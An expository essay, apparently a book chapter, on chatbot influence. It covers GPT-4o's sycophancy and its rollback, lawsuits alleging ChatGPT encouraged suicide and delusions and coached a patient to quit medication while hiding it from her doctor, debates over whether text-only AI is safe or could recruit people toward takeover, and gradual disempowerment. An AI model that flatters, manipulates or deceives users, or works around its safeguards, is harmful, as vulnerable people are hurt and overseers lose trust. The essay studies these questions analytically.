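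OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly explains the sycophancy. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published the week OpenAI withdrew the update, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

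Before the launch, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the users' response and launched it. The user test measured how much people liked the model over a short period, which should favor a flattering model.

The consequences eventually led to a correction, but largely through people. Staff at OpenAI watched how the model behaved, decided that something was wrong and replaced it. The system detected and corrected the problem within four days if "the system" means the company together with its model, but not if it means GPT-4o's weights alone.

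In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many paying customers had grown attached to GPT-4o and asked for it back, and OpenAI agreed within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said these users wanted more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

Yudkowsky and Soares say on the If Anyone Builds It site that the model flattered people out of habit and wasn't trying to gather supporters, and they ask what a cleverer system could do if it tried. They are right that no plan was necessary. But flattery doesn't seem to explain the whole protest, since some customers said they used the model for creative work, and people also complain when a shop stops selling a product they like.

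The protest also complicates an argument against chatbot agency. Barandiaran and Almendros require an agent to help keep itself in existence, which an ordinary chat doesn't do. GPT-4o's replies, taken together, did help keep GPT-4o available for another six months. But an apple variety that people enjoy also lasts longer, because growers keep planting it, and nobody thinks the apple is acting. In both cases, the thing that benefits doesn't adjust what it does. GPT-4o produced the same sort of replies before and after the protest because OpenAI had trained it to.

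OpenAI says that the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over warmth and enthusiasm. Users who had talked to GPT-4o and campaigned for it therefore changed its successors. By January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February. Software developers could still use it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were building their own versions a few days before the removal.

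### Loops and consciousness

Some people suspect that a chatbot in a closed loop would be closer to being conscious. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and co-authors used scientific theories of consciousness to draw up a list of indicators of it. They assumed, for the sake of the inquiry, that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. They consider a system with more of the indicators a stronger candidate for consciousness, but don't treat any single indicator as proof.

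Two of their indicators concern loops. A system has the agency indicator if it learns from feedback and selects its outputs in pursuit of goals, and more clearly so if it can balance competing goals. Chatbots trained on ratings plausibly meet the basic version, even if no user's rating ever reaches them, since paid raters also provide feedback. The case is weaker for a single conversation, because the weights stay fixed throughout.

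The embodiment indicator requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs, and to use that model in perception or control. The system doesn't need a biological body, and a program that controls a simulated body might qualify. The usual comparison is with an animal that turns its head and doesn't mistake the change in its view for movement in the world. A chatbot would come closer to this if it asked Nora about her rent because it predicted that she would reply with a figure it needed. It's hard to tell from the transcript whether the chatbot made that prediction or the question was just a likely thing to write at that point.

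Closing the slow loops would do little to satisfy this indicator. Nora's story might enter the training data of a later model, and her rating might change its weights, without the model representing either as the result of something it had written. Kulveit and colleagues note that even within a conversation, a language model's output becomes part of its input without a clear distinction between the two. They compare this to a psychiatric condition in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences. They suggest marking the model's text and the user's text differently. Chat products now commonly do this, but a model can have these labels without predicting what effects its words will have.

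Kulveit and colleagues expect tighter loops to make models more self-aware, meaning that they would know more about themselves and their situation. They imagine a person who sees only the feeds from dozens of security cameras and has to find herself in them. She could look for someone with her hair colour, but it would be quicker to wave and see which figure moves. A chatbot that could see the effects of its replies might identify itself in the same way. This knowledge would be useful and possibly dangerous, but a system could have it without feeling anything. Very few people think a thermostat has feelings, although it has a closed loop with the room it heats.

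## How courts treat conversations that end in harm

In July 2014 Conrad Roy, eighteen, died by suicide in Massachusetts. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, was seventeen and in another town. They rarely met, so almost all her involvement was by text message and phone. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced her to fifteen months.

Families who sue chatbot companies raise the same question of whether words sent from a distance can cause a death when the person who died took the final action.

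### Commonwealth v. Carter

The highest court in Massachusetts answered yes in 2016, when it allowed the prosecution to go ahead, and again in 2019, when it upheld the conviction. *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter* (Kafker, 2019) sets out the court's reasons.

The trial judge divided the evidence into two periods. In the first, which lasted almost two weeks, Carter helped Roy plan his suicide, scolded him for putting it off and made him promise to go through with it. The judge found this reckless but did not find that it caused Roy's death. Roy had done his own research and made his own preparations, and the judge treated him as the cause of his own actions.

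During the attempt, however, Roy became frightened and got out of the truck, as he had backed out of earlier attempts. Carter, who was on the phone, told him to get back in, and he did. She did not call emergency services or his family. The judge found that this instruction, together with her failure to help, caused his death.

Roy still performed the final act himself, and suicide usually breaks the chain of legal causation. The court held that his did not because Carter had overpowered his will. Roy was mentally ill and already attempting suicide when Carter, his closest confidant, told him to continue. His act was therefore not the free choice that Hart and Honoré's theory requires to break the chain.

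But Roy had been just as ill, and under much the same pressure, during the two weeks when the judge held him responsible for his own actions. The difference was that he had now changed his mind about killing himself, and Carter persuaded him to go through with it. Without her instruction, he would probably have survived that evening. The judge said it didn't matter that Roy might have died in a later attempt, since the question was what caused this death.

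There was little evidence of Carter's instruction. Nobody recorded the calls, and the court knew what she had said mainly because she told a friend about it two months later. The court accepted her account because it matched the phone records and earlier messages. In a chatbot case, the transcript usually preserves every word, though it doesn't show what the person was thinking or what else happened that day.

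### Free speech and the missing line

Carter argued that the US Constitution protected her words. The court replied that manslaughter law punishes recklessly causing a death by any means, and that people can commit many crimes by speaking. It relied on an established exception for speech integral to a crime. It also held that the conviction would survive the strictest constitutional test, because the state was protecting life and had punished only pressure that overcame a person's will to live. The ruling did not extend to general discussion of suicide or to a family's conversation with a terminally ill adult about the end of life.

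Critics object that the ruling draws no clear line. Parents, teachers and employers all put pressure on people, some of whom are depressed, and the court did not explain how to tell when pressure has overpowered someone's will. Roy could also have hung up. Critics also object that suicide is not a crime, so it is unclear which crime Carter's speech was part of. The court answered that the crime was manslaughter, but her words amounted to manslaughter only if they caused Roy's death. The free-speech exception therefore depends on the finding about causation, which depends on whether her pressure overpowered his will, and nobody knows how to measure that.

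The critics are right about the test, although Carter's own case was extreme. She knew about Roy's earlier attempts and that he was in danger at that moment, and she gave him a direct instruction. The court called such conduct different in kind, not just in degree, from the speech it wanted to protect. That distinction is hard to accept, because pressure and vulnerability both come in degrees. A judge deciding a case about a less direct message, sent the day before, would get little help from the ruling.

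The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020, so the ruling binds only the courts of Massachusetts. It also concerns a person whose knowledge and recklessness a court could examine. Families suing over chatbots have mostly brought a different kind of claim, against the companies.

### The cases in San Francisco

In February 2026 a California judge grouped twelve suits against OpenAI under the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) allows the courts to handle the suits' shared questions together, without deciding whether any claim is true. OpenAI supported the grouping, and two plaintiffs opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

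The original request to coordinate the ChatGPT product liability cases covered eight lawsuits. Five concerned deaths, including those of two people under eighteen, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In four of the eight, the families allege that OpenAI broke a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and in one of those they also allege manslaughter. The families cite criminal law in these civil suits to support a claim of negligence. They argue that a company that breaks a law meant to protect people has failed to take proper care.

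The families' lawyers focus mostly on ChatGPT's design. They allege that OpenAI made the product unreasonably dangerous because it stored intimate details, imitated human empathy, tended to affirm whatever users felt and prolonged conversations. They say these features and its constant availability made users dependent on it and displaced other people in their lives. They also accuse OpenAI of testing too little and failing to warn users.

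Of these allegations, the one about flattery has the most research support. The evidence on lasting dependence is much weaker, and no experiment has tested whether such features cause suicide.

### Raine and the defence of misuse

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at sixteen, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his own life. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI could have stopped such conversations with the technology it used to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

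The plaintiffs argue that Adam's act doesn't break the causal chain because the chatbot's design made it foreseeable. A company that builds a chatbot to be affirming and always available can expect that some desperate people will confide in it and that affirmation will be dangerous for them. In American law, a later act generally breaks the chain only if it was unforeseeable, so in this argument foreseeability largely replaces the overborne will that established causation in Carter's case.

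OpenAI denies the allegations. It told the court that, if anything could be called a cause, Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had tried to bypass its safeguards.

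The claims in that list need separate answers, because a use can be unauthorised and still be easy to foresee. Some people will stand on the top step of a ladder despite the warning label, and product liability law generally expects makers to allow for misuse they can foresee. OpenAI's data from 2025 suggest that conversations with suicidal people are common. In a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.35 million people out of 900 million users. The Raines would still have to show what OpenAI knew before their son died, and that it could have foreseen both the conversations and the effect of ChatGPT's replies.

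The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to respond to signs of danger, and that Adam repeatedly received advice that might have saved him. But they may also suggest that the system detected the danger many times and continued the conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Carter had also urged Roy to get professional help, some weeks before his death, and that did not excuse what she told him later. A jury would therefore need to see what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals, especially towards the end.

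In California, a defendant's conduct counts as a cause of harm if it was a substantial factor in bringing it about, as Ayanian explains in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. The Raines therefore don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. Lawyers often illustrate this test with two fires that merge and burn down a house. If either fire alone would have been enough, neither passes the "but for" test, because the house would have burned without it, but each was a substantial factor. Suicide usually has several causes, and the substantial factor test lets a court hold a company responsible for one of them, though the court must still decide whether ChatGPT made a real contribution.

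### From the chatbot's act to the company's design

The Raines' claims include strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A plaintiff might show that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or that a safer design was feasible. The court examines how the company built the product and doesn't have to decide whether the product acted, intended anything or meant what it said.

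Suing over the design also lets a court look for recklessness in the people who made the chatbot, rather than in the chatbot itself, which may have no state of mind to examine. If OpenAI's staff chose to include a feature, their reasons and the tests they ran are ordinary evidence. A negligence claim depends on whether those people took enough care, while a strict liability claim depends only on the product.

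To find out whether a defect caused a death, one compares the actual conversation with the one the person would have had with a safer chatbot, not with having no conversation. If a user would have ignored the safer version, or switched to another company's product and received the same replies, the conversation might have contributed to his death even though the defect did not. Conversely, a defect could have caused a death even if the conversation did the user no harm compared with silence, because a better-designed chatbot would have persuaded him to phone his sister.

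OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product and calls it a "software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The label matters because strict liability generally covers products but not services. Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. One California judge treated Facebook as more like a service, while a federal judge looked at each feature separately. The second approach seems better suited to chatbots, since the families are complaining about particular features.

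Another difficulty is that nobody at OpenAI wrote the sentences that ChatGPT sent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that developers can't say precisely why a model chooses one word over another, and the National Law Review suggests that the usual analysis of design defects may therefore not fit. But a court can examine the design without tracing each word to a line of code. To measure how the design affected the text, experts could run the same conversation many times with the memory on and off, or with and without a rule that ends certain exchanges, and count the dangerous replies. People at OpenAI chose those features, whatever they understood about the model's weights. These tests wouldn't show how the text affected the person who read it.

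### What Garcia left undecided

The ruling that both sides cite most often is from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother alleged that her son died by suicide because of his conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of it proceed.

In *Garcia*, the judge treated the chatbot as a product for the mother's claims about its design. Character.AI also argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's speech. The judge let the company raise that right on their behalf but wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was protected speech. It was unclear whether anybody had spoken in the sense that the Constitution protects, whereas in Carter's case everyone agreed that a person had spoken and the argument was about whether the law could punish her.

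At this early stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling did not decide whether the chatbot caused the boy's death. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the parties later settled before the court reached the merits. It also treats the ruling as leaving open whether the chatbot was a product, a more cautious reading than the National Law Review's. As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether a chatbot caused a death in *Garcia* or in the cases against OpenAI described here.

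Technology companies have another possible defence in Section 230, an American law that protects online services from many claims over what other people publish on them. The law fits social media better than chatbots, because a chatbot's maker supplies the system that writes the replies. Plaintiffs also try to avoid the law by suing over the chatbot's design, as they have done with social media products.

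### One conversation and two deaths

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Two lawsuits allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including the belief that his mother was spying on him. The executor of her estate sued in state court, and that case is now part of the San Francisco group. Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court.

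OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or halt the second case because of the first, and in April 2026 he refused. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused the killing is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged them in a way that caused the suicide, and he did not decide either one.

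The distinction seems right, even though much of the text is the same. A man who believes his mother is trying to kill him might attack her because of that belief. He might then take his own life because of the delusion, or because he has realised what he did. In the second case, ChatGPT would have contributed to the suicide by contributing to the killing. The difference between the victims also matters for OpenAI's defence, because it can say that Soelberg misused its product but can't say the same of his mother, who wasn't using it.

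Soelberg's estate alleges that the deaths would not have happened but for his "relationship" with ChatGPT. It also describes him as "more than ready to believe" the delusional world it says ChatGPT created. OpenAI could use that phrase to argue that his illness explains the deaths. The estate could answer that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will inevitably have some who are ready to believe such things, and that its makers should design it with them in mind. His readiness to believe is relevant to how much ChatGPT contributed to the deaths, but it doesn't rule out a contribution.

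### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, alleges in a lawsuit that the accused man discussed his plans with ChatGPT, and that it either failed to "connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognise the threat. Other relatives and survivors have also sued.

OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 25 November 2026).

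Part of Joshi's claim is about a failure to act. American law does not generally require people to rescue strangers or report suspicions. Carter had a duty to help Roy only because, in the courts' view, her own instruction had put him in danger. By that reasoning, showing that ChatGPT made the attack more likely or more deadly would give the plaintiffs a better claim than showing only that it failed to detect a coming attack.

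It is also hard to say what OpenAI knew. The messages were on its computers, but reports of the case include no allegation that an employee had read them before the shooting. Carter, by contrast, heard what was happening and understood it. If a system processes a threat and nobody at the company sees it, a court could find that the company knew about it, should have known, or did not know. Joshi's design claim relies on the second option, since she argues that a properly designed product would have recognised the danger.

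Before a court can decide whether a chatbot contributed to someone's actions, it has to decide whether the person did what they are accused of. In a suit filed in October 2026, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April, saying the evidence was insufficient, so the court can't assume there was a plan.

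### Bowen Wan's medication

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy and died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, designed a schedule for her to stop taking her medication without a doctor's approval and was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

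According to the complaint, ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision but later advised her to hide the change from a doctor, praised her for refusing a blood test and told her that worrying symptoms were harmless. If the parents' account is true, ChatGPT helped remove a protection that was present in the trials of medical advice, where a physician could still correct the chatbot's suggestions.

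Their case needs two causal links, one of which is between ChatGPT's replies and Wan's decision to stop the medication. Wan raised the idea herself, because she feared that the drug was affecting her speech in job interviews, so OpenAI may argue that she would have stopped anyway. But a detailed schedule and repeated reassurance could still have led her to act on the idea, and a person who reports alarming symptoms might well abandon the plan if told to call a doctor.

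The other causal link is between stopping the medication and her death. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and tests found little of the drug in her body. This is consistent with the parents' account, but people who take their medication can also die this way. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes* (2026) rightly notes that the medical findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused her death. If both links were only probable, the whole chain would be less probable than either. To use invented numbers, if the first link had a 70% chance of holding and the second had an 80% chance given the first, the chance that both hold would be 56%.

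The parents also argue that medication deserved the same kind of firm rule as copyright, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains. Under OpenAI's public rulebook, users can't override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, while the guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority. This difference is good evidence that OpenAI could impose firm rules and chose where to do so. But a ban on all advice about prescriptions would also stop a chatbot from telling a patient that it is dangerous to quit a drug suddenly. A narrower rule against providing schedules for quitting a drug without medical supervision would avoid that problem.

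OpenAI called the case heartbreaking. It said that ChatGPT should not replace professional care and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. The lawsuit concerns whether a safer design was already feasible when Wan was using ChatGPT.

### A path without a rate

A transcript can show how a chatbot's text may have contributed to a death. If someone describes a plan, a chatbot approves it, and the person carries it out an hour later, it would be unreasonable to deny that text can do harm. Even one well-documented case justifies looking for a way to prevent such harm.

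Lawsuits can't show how often chatbots influence what people do. Families sue after a death, and usually after finding disturbing messages. Someone who was persuaded by a chatbot to call a friend has no reason to sue, and probably nobody else will ever read that conversation. More than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in their conversations with a chatbot, so some would die soon afterwards even if the chatbot had no effect.

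Suppose that, of 100,000 suicidal people who talk to a chatbot, 100 would have died within a year without it. If the chatbot saves 30 of them but leads to the deaths of 10 others, 80 people die. If it saves 10 and leads to the deaths of 30 others, 120 die. Lawyers could find a dozen terrible transcripts in either case. Researchers would need to know what happened to everyone, including people whose conversations ended well, to tell the two cases apart. Even in the better case, 10 families would have lost someone because of the chatbot, and the 30 lives saved would not show that its design was safe enough.

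### Eight states and a different claim

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight October suits share lawyers and long passages of text. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful.

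The states give examples of ChatGPT allegedly assisting with violence and suicide, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging delusions. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitations of human emotion to keep people talking, and collected children's data without proper consent. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) explain in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that these cases use existing consumer law to challenge the design of an AI product without waiting for federal rules on AI.

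Under consumer law, a state that accuses a company of deceiving the public usually doesn't need to show that a particular conversation killed a particular person. It can instead compare what the company promised with what the company knew about the product. Internal test results and any records of how often the safeguards failed would be important evidence. A court could therefore order OpenAI to pay penalties or change ChatGPT without deciding what caused Adam Raine's death or anyone else's.

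## What this changes in accounts of AI risk

People who assess the risks of AI have to judge a system before it has harmed anyone, whereas a court examines a conversation after a death. Some assessors consider text-only systems among the safer kinds. *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) mentions the argument that because ChatGPT is text-based, it isn't dangerous.

A narrower version of the idea appears in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that might become capable of causing disasters. The framework lists several claims that could show that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, is still safe to use. One is that the model can't do harm because it "lacks access to output channels".

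### The argument from confinement

Written out in full, the argument that a text-only system is safe has three premises:

1. A system with only a chat interface sends text to people and operates nothing else.
2. That text does serious physical harm only if somebody who reads it does something harmful.
3. People won't do anything seriously harmful because of a chatbot's text.
4. Therefore a system with only a chat interface won't cause serious physical harm.

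People who make this argument usually mention the interface but leave out the claim about readers, which the conclusion depends on. OpenAI's version avoids this problem if a user's screen counts as an output channel. A model whose text nobody reads can't influence or help anyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system can pay people, trick them or simply ask. Their reply also has three premises:

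1. A system that exchanges messages with people can ask them to do things, deceive them or offer them money.
2. Some people will do what it wants as a result.
3. People can do physical things that the system can't do itself.
4. Therefore the system can cause physical changes through people, including harmful ones.

The evidence on influence mainly concerns what people will do. The petition experiments and the hospital experiment in Sichuan show that text leads people to act, but neither found serious harm, so they don't directly refute the confinement argument's claim about readers. No ethical experiment could test that claim directly. The lawsuits do concern serious harm, but no court has yet decided whether a chatbot caused it.

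A chatbot can ask or deceive people through a chat interface alone, but it has no money, so it could only promise to pay them. To actually pay them, it would need tool use or a person with a bank account.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further on the If Anyone Builds It site, suggesting that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. This also assumes that the system could find people willing to do something dangerous and keep them working without anybody stepping in. The experiments on petitions and donations don't support that assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares could correctly answer that the experiments tested much weaker systems, but then their case depends on what future systems will be able to do and has little support from present evidence.

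Rosenberg answers the text-only argument by saying that companies are moving to voices and lifelike faces. That concedes too much, because the petition experiments used only text. His comparison with a thermostat is more useful. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot working for a sponsor could try an argument, read the user's reaction and change its approach to get closer to the sponsor's goal, much as a thermostat adjusts the heating to reach a target temperature. So far, though, adjusting to the individual seems to matter less than he expected, judging by the large British study of political opinions.

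### Influence over many people and control over one

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that results like these show chatbots have much power. Attention is scarce outside a paid experiment, and the petition researchers, Hackenburg and colleagues, describe the acts they measured as fairly easy. They want to see whether the effects extend to things like vaccination and dieting. However, the chatbots' effects on petition signing matched, and often exceeded, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages in earlier randomised experiments. A chatbot as persuasive as a good canvasser is worth taking seriously, but that level of influence falls well short of controlling the public.

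The experiments also left out competition between persuaders, since a chatbot argued for one side and nobody argued for the other. During a real campaign, someone might hear from chatbots on both sides, as well as from relatives. If the two chatbots are equally persuasive, their effects on the result may largely cancel out.

Even a large average effect gives little control over any particular person. In the second petition study, the persuasive conversation produced 197 extra signers per thousand people. Assuming that it put nobody off, it made no difference to whether the other 803 signed, so someone who needed one particular person's signature could not have relied on it.

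A system that can choose among many people may not need control over any of them. Suppose a plan needs five people to do one thing each, and one person in five agrees when asked. If the system has to rely on five particular people, the chance that they all agree is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If it can replace anyone who refuses, it will need to ask an average of 25 people to find five who agree.

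People who refuse a request can also report it. If, to use invented numbers, each person asked has a 20% chance of agreeing and one in ten of those who refuse reports the request, each person has an 8% chance of reporting it. The system then finds a willing person before anyone reports it about 71% of the time (20 ÷ 28), but does so five times in a row only about 19% of the time. Readers' protection against a harmful plan therefore depends on how many of them report it as well as how many refuse. Hopefully, far fewer people would agree to an obviously dangerous plan and far more would report it.

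### Losing influence gradually

Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that wants something from people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower risk that doesn't require any AI to seek power. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well, and give two explanations. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably well. Kulveit and colleagues think we hardly notice this dependence because it has never been absent.

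The economy is their clearest example. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Most people have money to buy things like coffee because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, less of the money goes to workers, and they lose much of their say in what the economy produces. This can happen without any company wanting it, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't.

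Trouble in one area can then spread to others. Voters might ask the government to protect their jobs, but companies that have grown rich from AI can spend money to change policy and public opinion. A government that raises most of its taxes from AI profits also has less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. People might stay comfortable or even get richer while their share of influence shrinks, or AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford basic necessities. The researchers think this loss of influence could become permanent and might even end in human extinction.

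Most of this argument is about AI replacing human work, and it could be right even if chatbots never persuaded anyone. Conversations matter to it when people hand over choices, such as what to buy or whom to confide in, and when people stop learning. Kulveit and colleagues expect workers and firms to invest less in any skill that AI seems likely to take over, which makes AI more likely to take it over. Nora's decision to let the chatbot write her spreadsheet formulas is a small example. The experiment in which programmers learned less with an assistant also fits the pattern, but it took about an hour, and the prediction is about whole societies over years.

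*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems, with no single defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's material needs. A company could miss the problem even if it tested each of its models carefully.

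*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a strong assumption, because the economy that is failing people would have to keep supplying chips, electricity and investment. Companies lose sales when their customers have no wages, and hungry voters tend to demand action. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that AI businesses might increasingly trade with one another, but an economy would have to reach that point without a crisis severe enough to make people intervene.

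It's also doubtful that institutions look after people mainly because they need their labour. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could point to oil-rich autocracies. They could add that even Norway needs people to staff its ministries and police, so no existing country shows what happens when institutions stop needing people. That is a fair answer, but it also means history can't directly confirm their prediction.

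The early steps of the argument are easier to believe than the later ones. Competition pushes firms to automate, and people hand over decisions they used to make. Whether people lose influence permanently as a result depends on how governments and voters respond. A lasting fall in labour's share of the American economy, which has stayed near 60% for over a century, would be one useful sign that this is happening.

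### How small effects add up

Gradual disempowerment is hard to put into numbers, but a simpler question about scale isn't. Suppose that N people ask a chatbot about some choice, such as whether to see a doctor, and that a share e of them do something different because of the answer. Of those, a share q move in one direction, say towards seeing the doctor, and the rest move in the other. The average net change in the number of people who see a doctor is:

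N × e × (2q − 1)

If everyone moves the same way, q is 1 and the net change is N × e. If the chatbot's errors are equally likely to push people either way, q is 0.5 and the net change averages zero. Chance will still leave a small imbalance, typically about √(N × e), if the errors are independent.

| People asking | Share who act differently | Number who act differently | Net change if all move the same way | Net change if 60% move one way | Typical imbalance if errors are random |
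|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 32 |
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 316 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 million | 1 million | 200,000 | 1,000 |

The direction of the errors matters more as the number of users grows. If errors affect 1% of 10,000 users, the net change is ten times larger when they all push the same way than when their directions are random. With 100 million users, it is a thousand times larger. Even if only 60% of the errors push one way and 40% push the other, the net change at that scale is 200 times larger than random errors would produce.

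A single chatbot is likely to push its users in the same direction because the same weights produce everyone's answers. People also give bad advice, but their prejudices vary. When the chatbot in Sichuan mentioned tests, it recommended them to nearly everyone. Competition between companies helps only if their models make different errors. The two pension recommendations did differ. But further training made every open model that Yao and colleagues tested quicker to abandon correct answers, so some errors may be common to the whole industry.

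People can be harmed even when the net change is zero. If 5,000 people skip a medicine they need and another 5,000 take the same medicine without needing it, total use stays the same but 10,000 people are worse off. Net change matters for outcomes that depend on totals, such as elections or the demand for hospital scans. The number of people who act differently is a better starting point for assessing injuries, and competition between persuaders may not reduce that number.

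Outside researchers would struggle to detect effects this small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 30.1%, a researcher would need about 3.3 million people in each group. Only a company with a very popular chatbot could run such an experiment, so any rule that relies on outside researchers to find these effects will miss most of them.

### What OpenAI and Google track

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in its first framework, in December 2023, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It removed persuasion from the second version, in April 2025. The framework now covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable and new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and its harm must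 be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet these criteria, but didn't say which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that other policies would cover them, including investigations of misuse and restrictions on political campaigning. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the changes to the framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories.

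Difficulty of measurement is a weak reason for leaving persuasion out, since researchers have now measured its effects on petitions and donations. It is less clear whether the risk is new. Human canvassers have long existed, but OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if it was previously impossible at that scale or cost. OpenAI has a better case on the other criteria. Persuasion usually works slowly, other people can answer it, and no experiment has come close to showing harm to thousands of people. But a country can't easily rerun an election, so some of the harm might be impossible to remedy.

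OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. No result on persuasion alone would trigger safeguards under the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported in August that another version of the framework was in preparation.

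Influence has returned to OpenAI's rules through a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to show how it meets Californian and European requirements. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The sections on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control each set out three tiers of capability, but the section on manipulation has none. OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory, and that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing a model beforehand.

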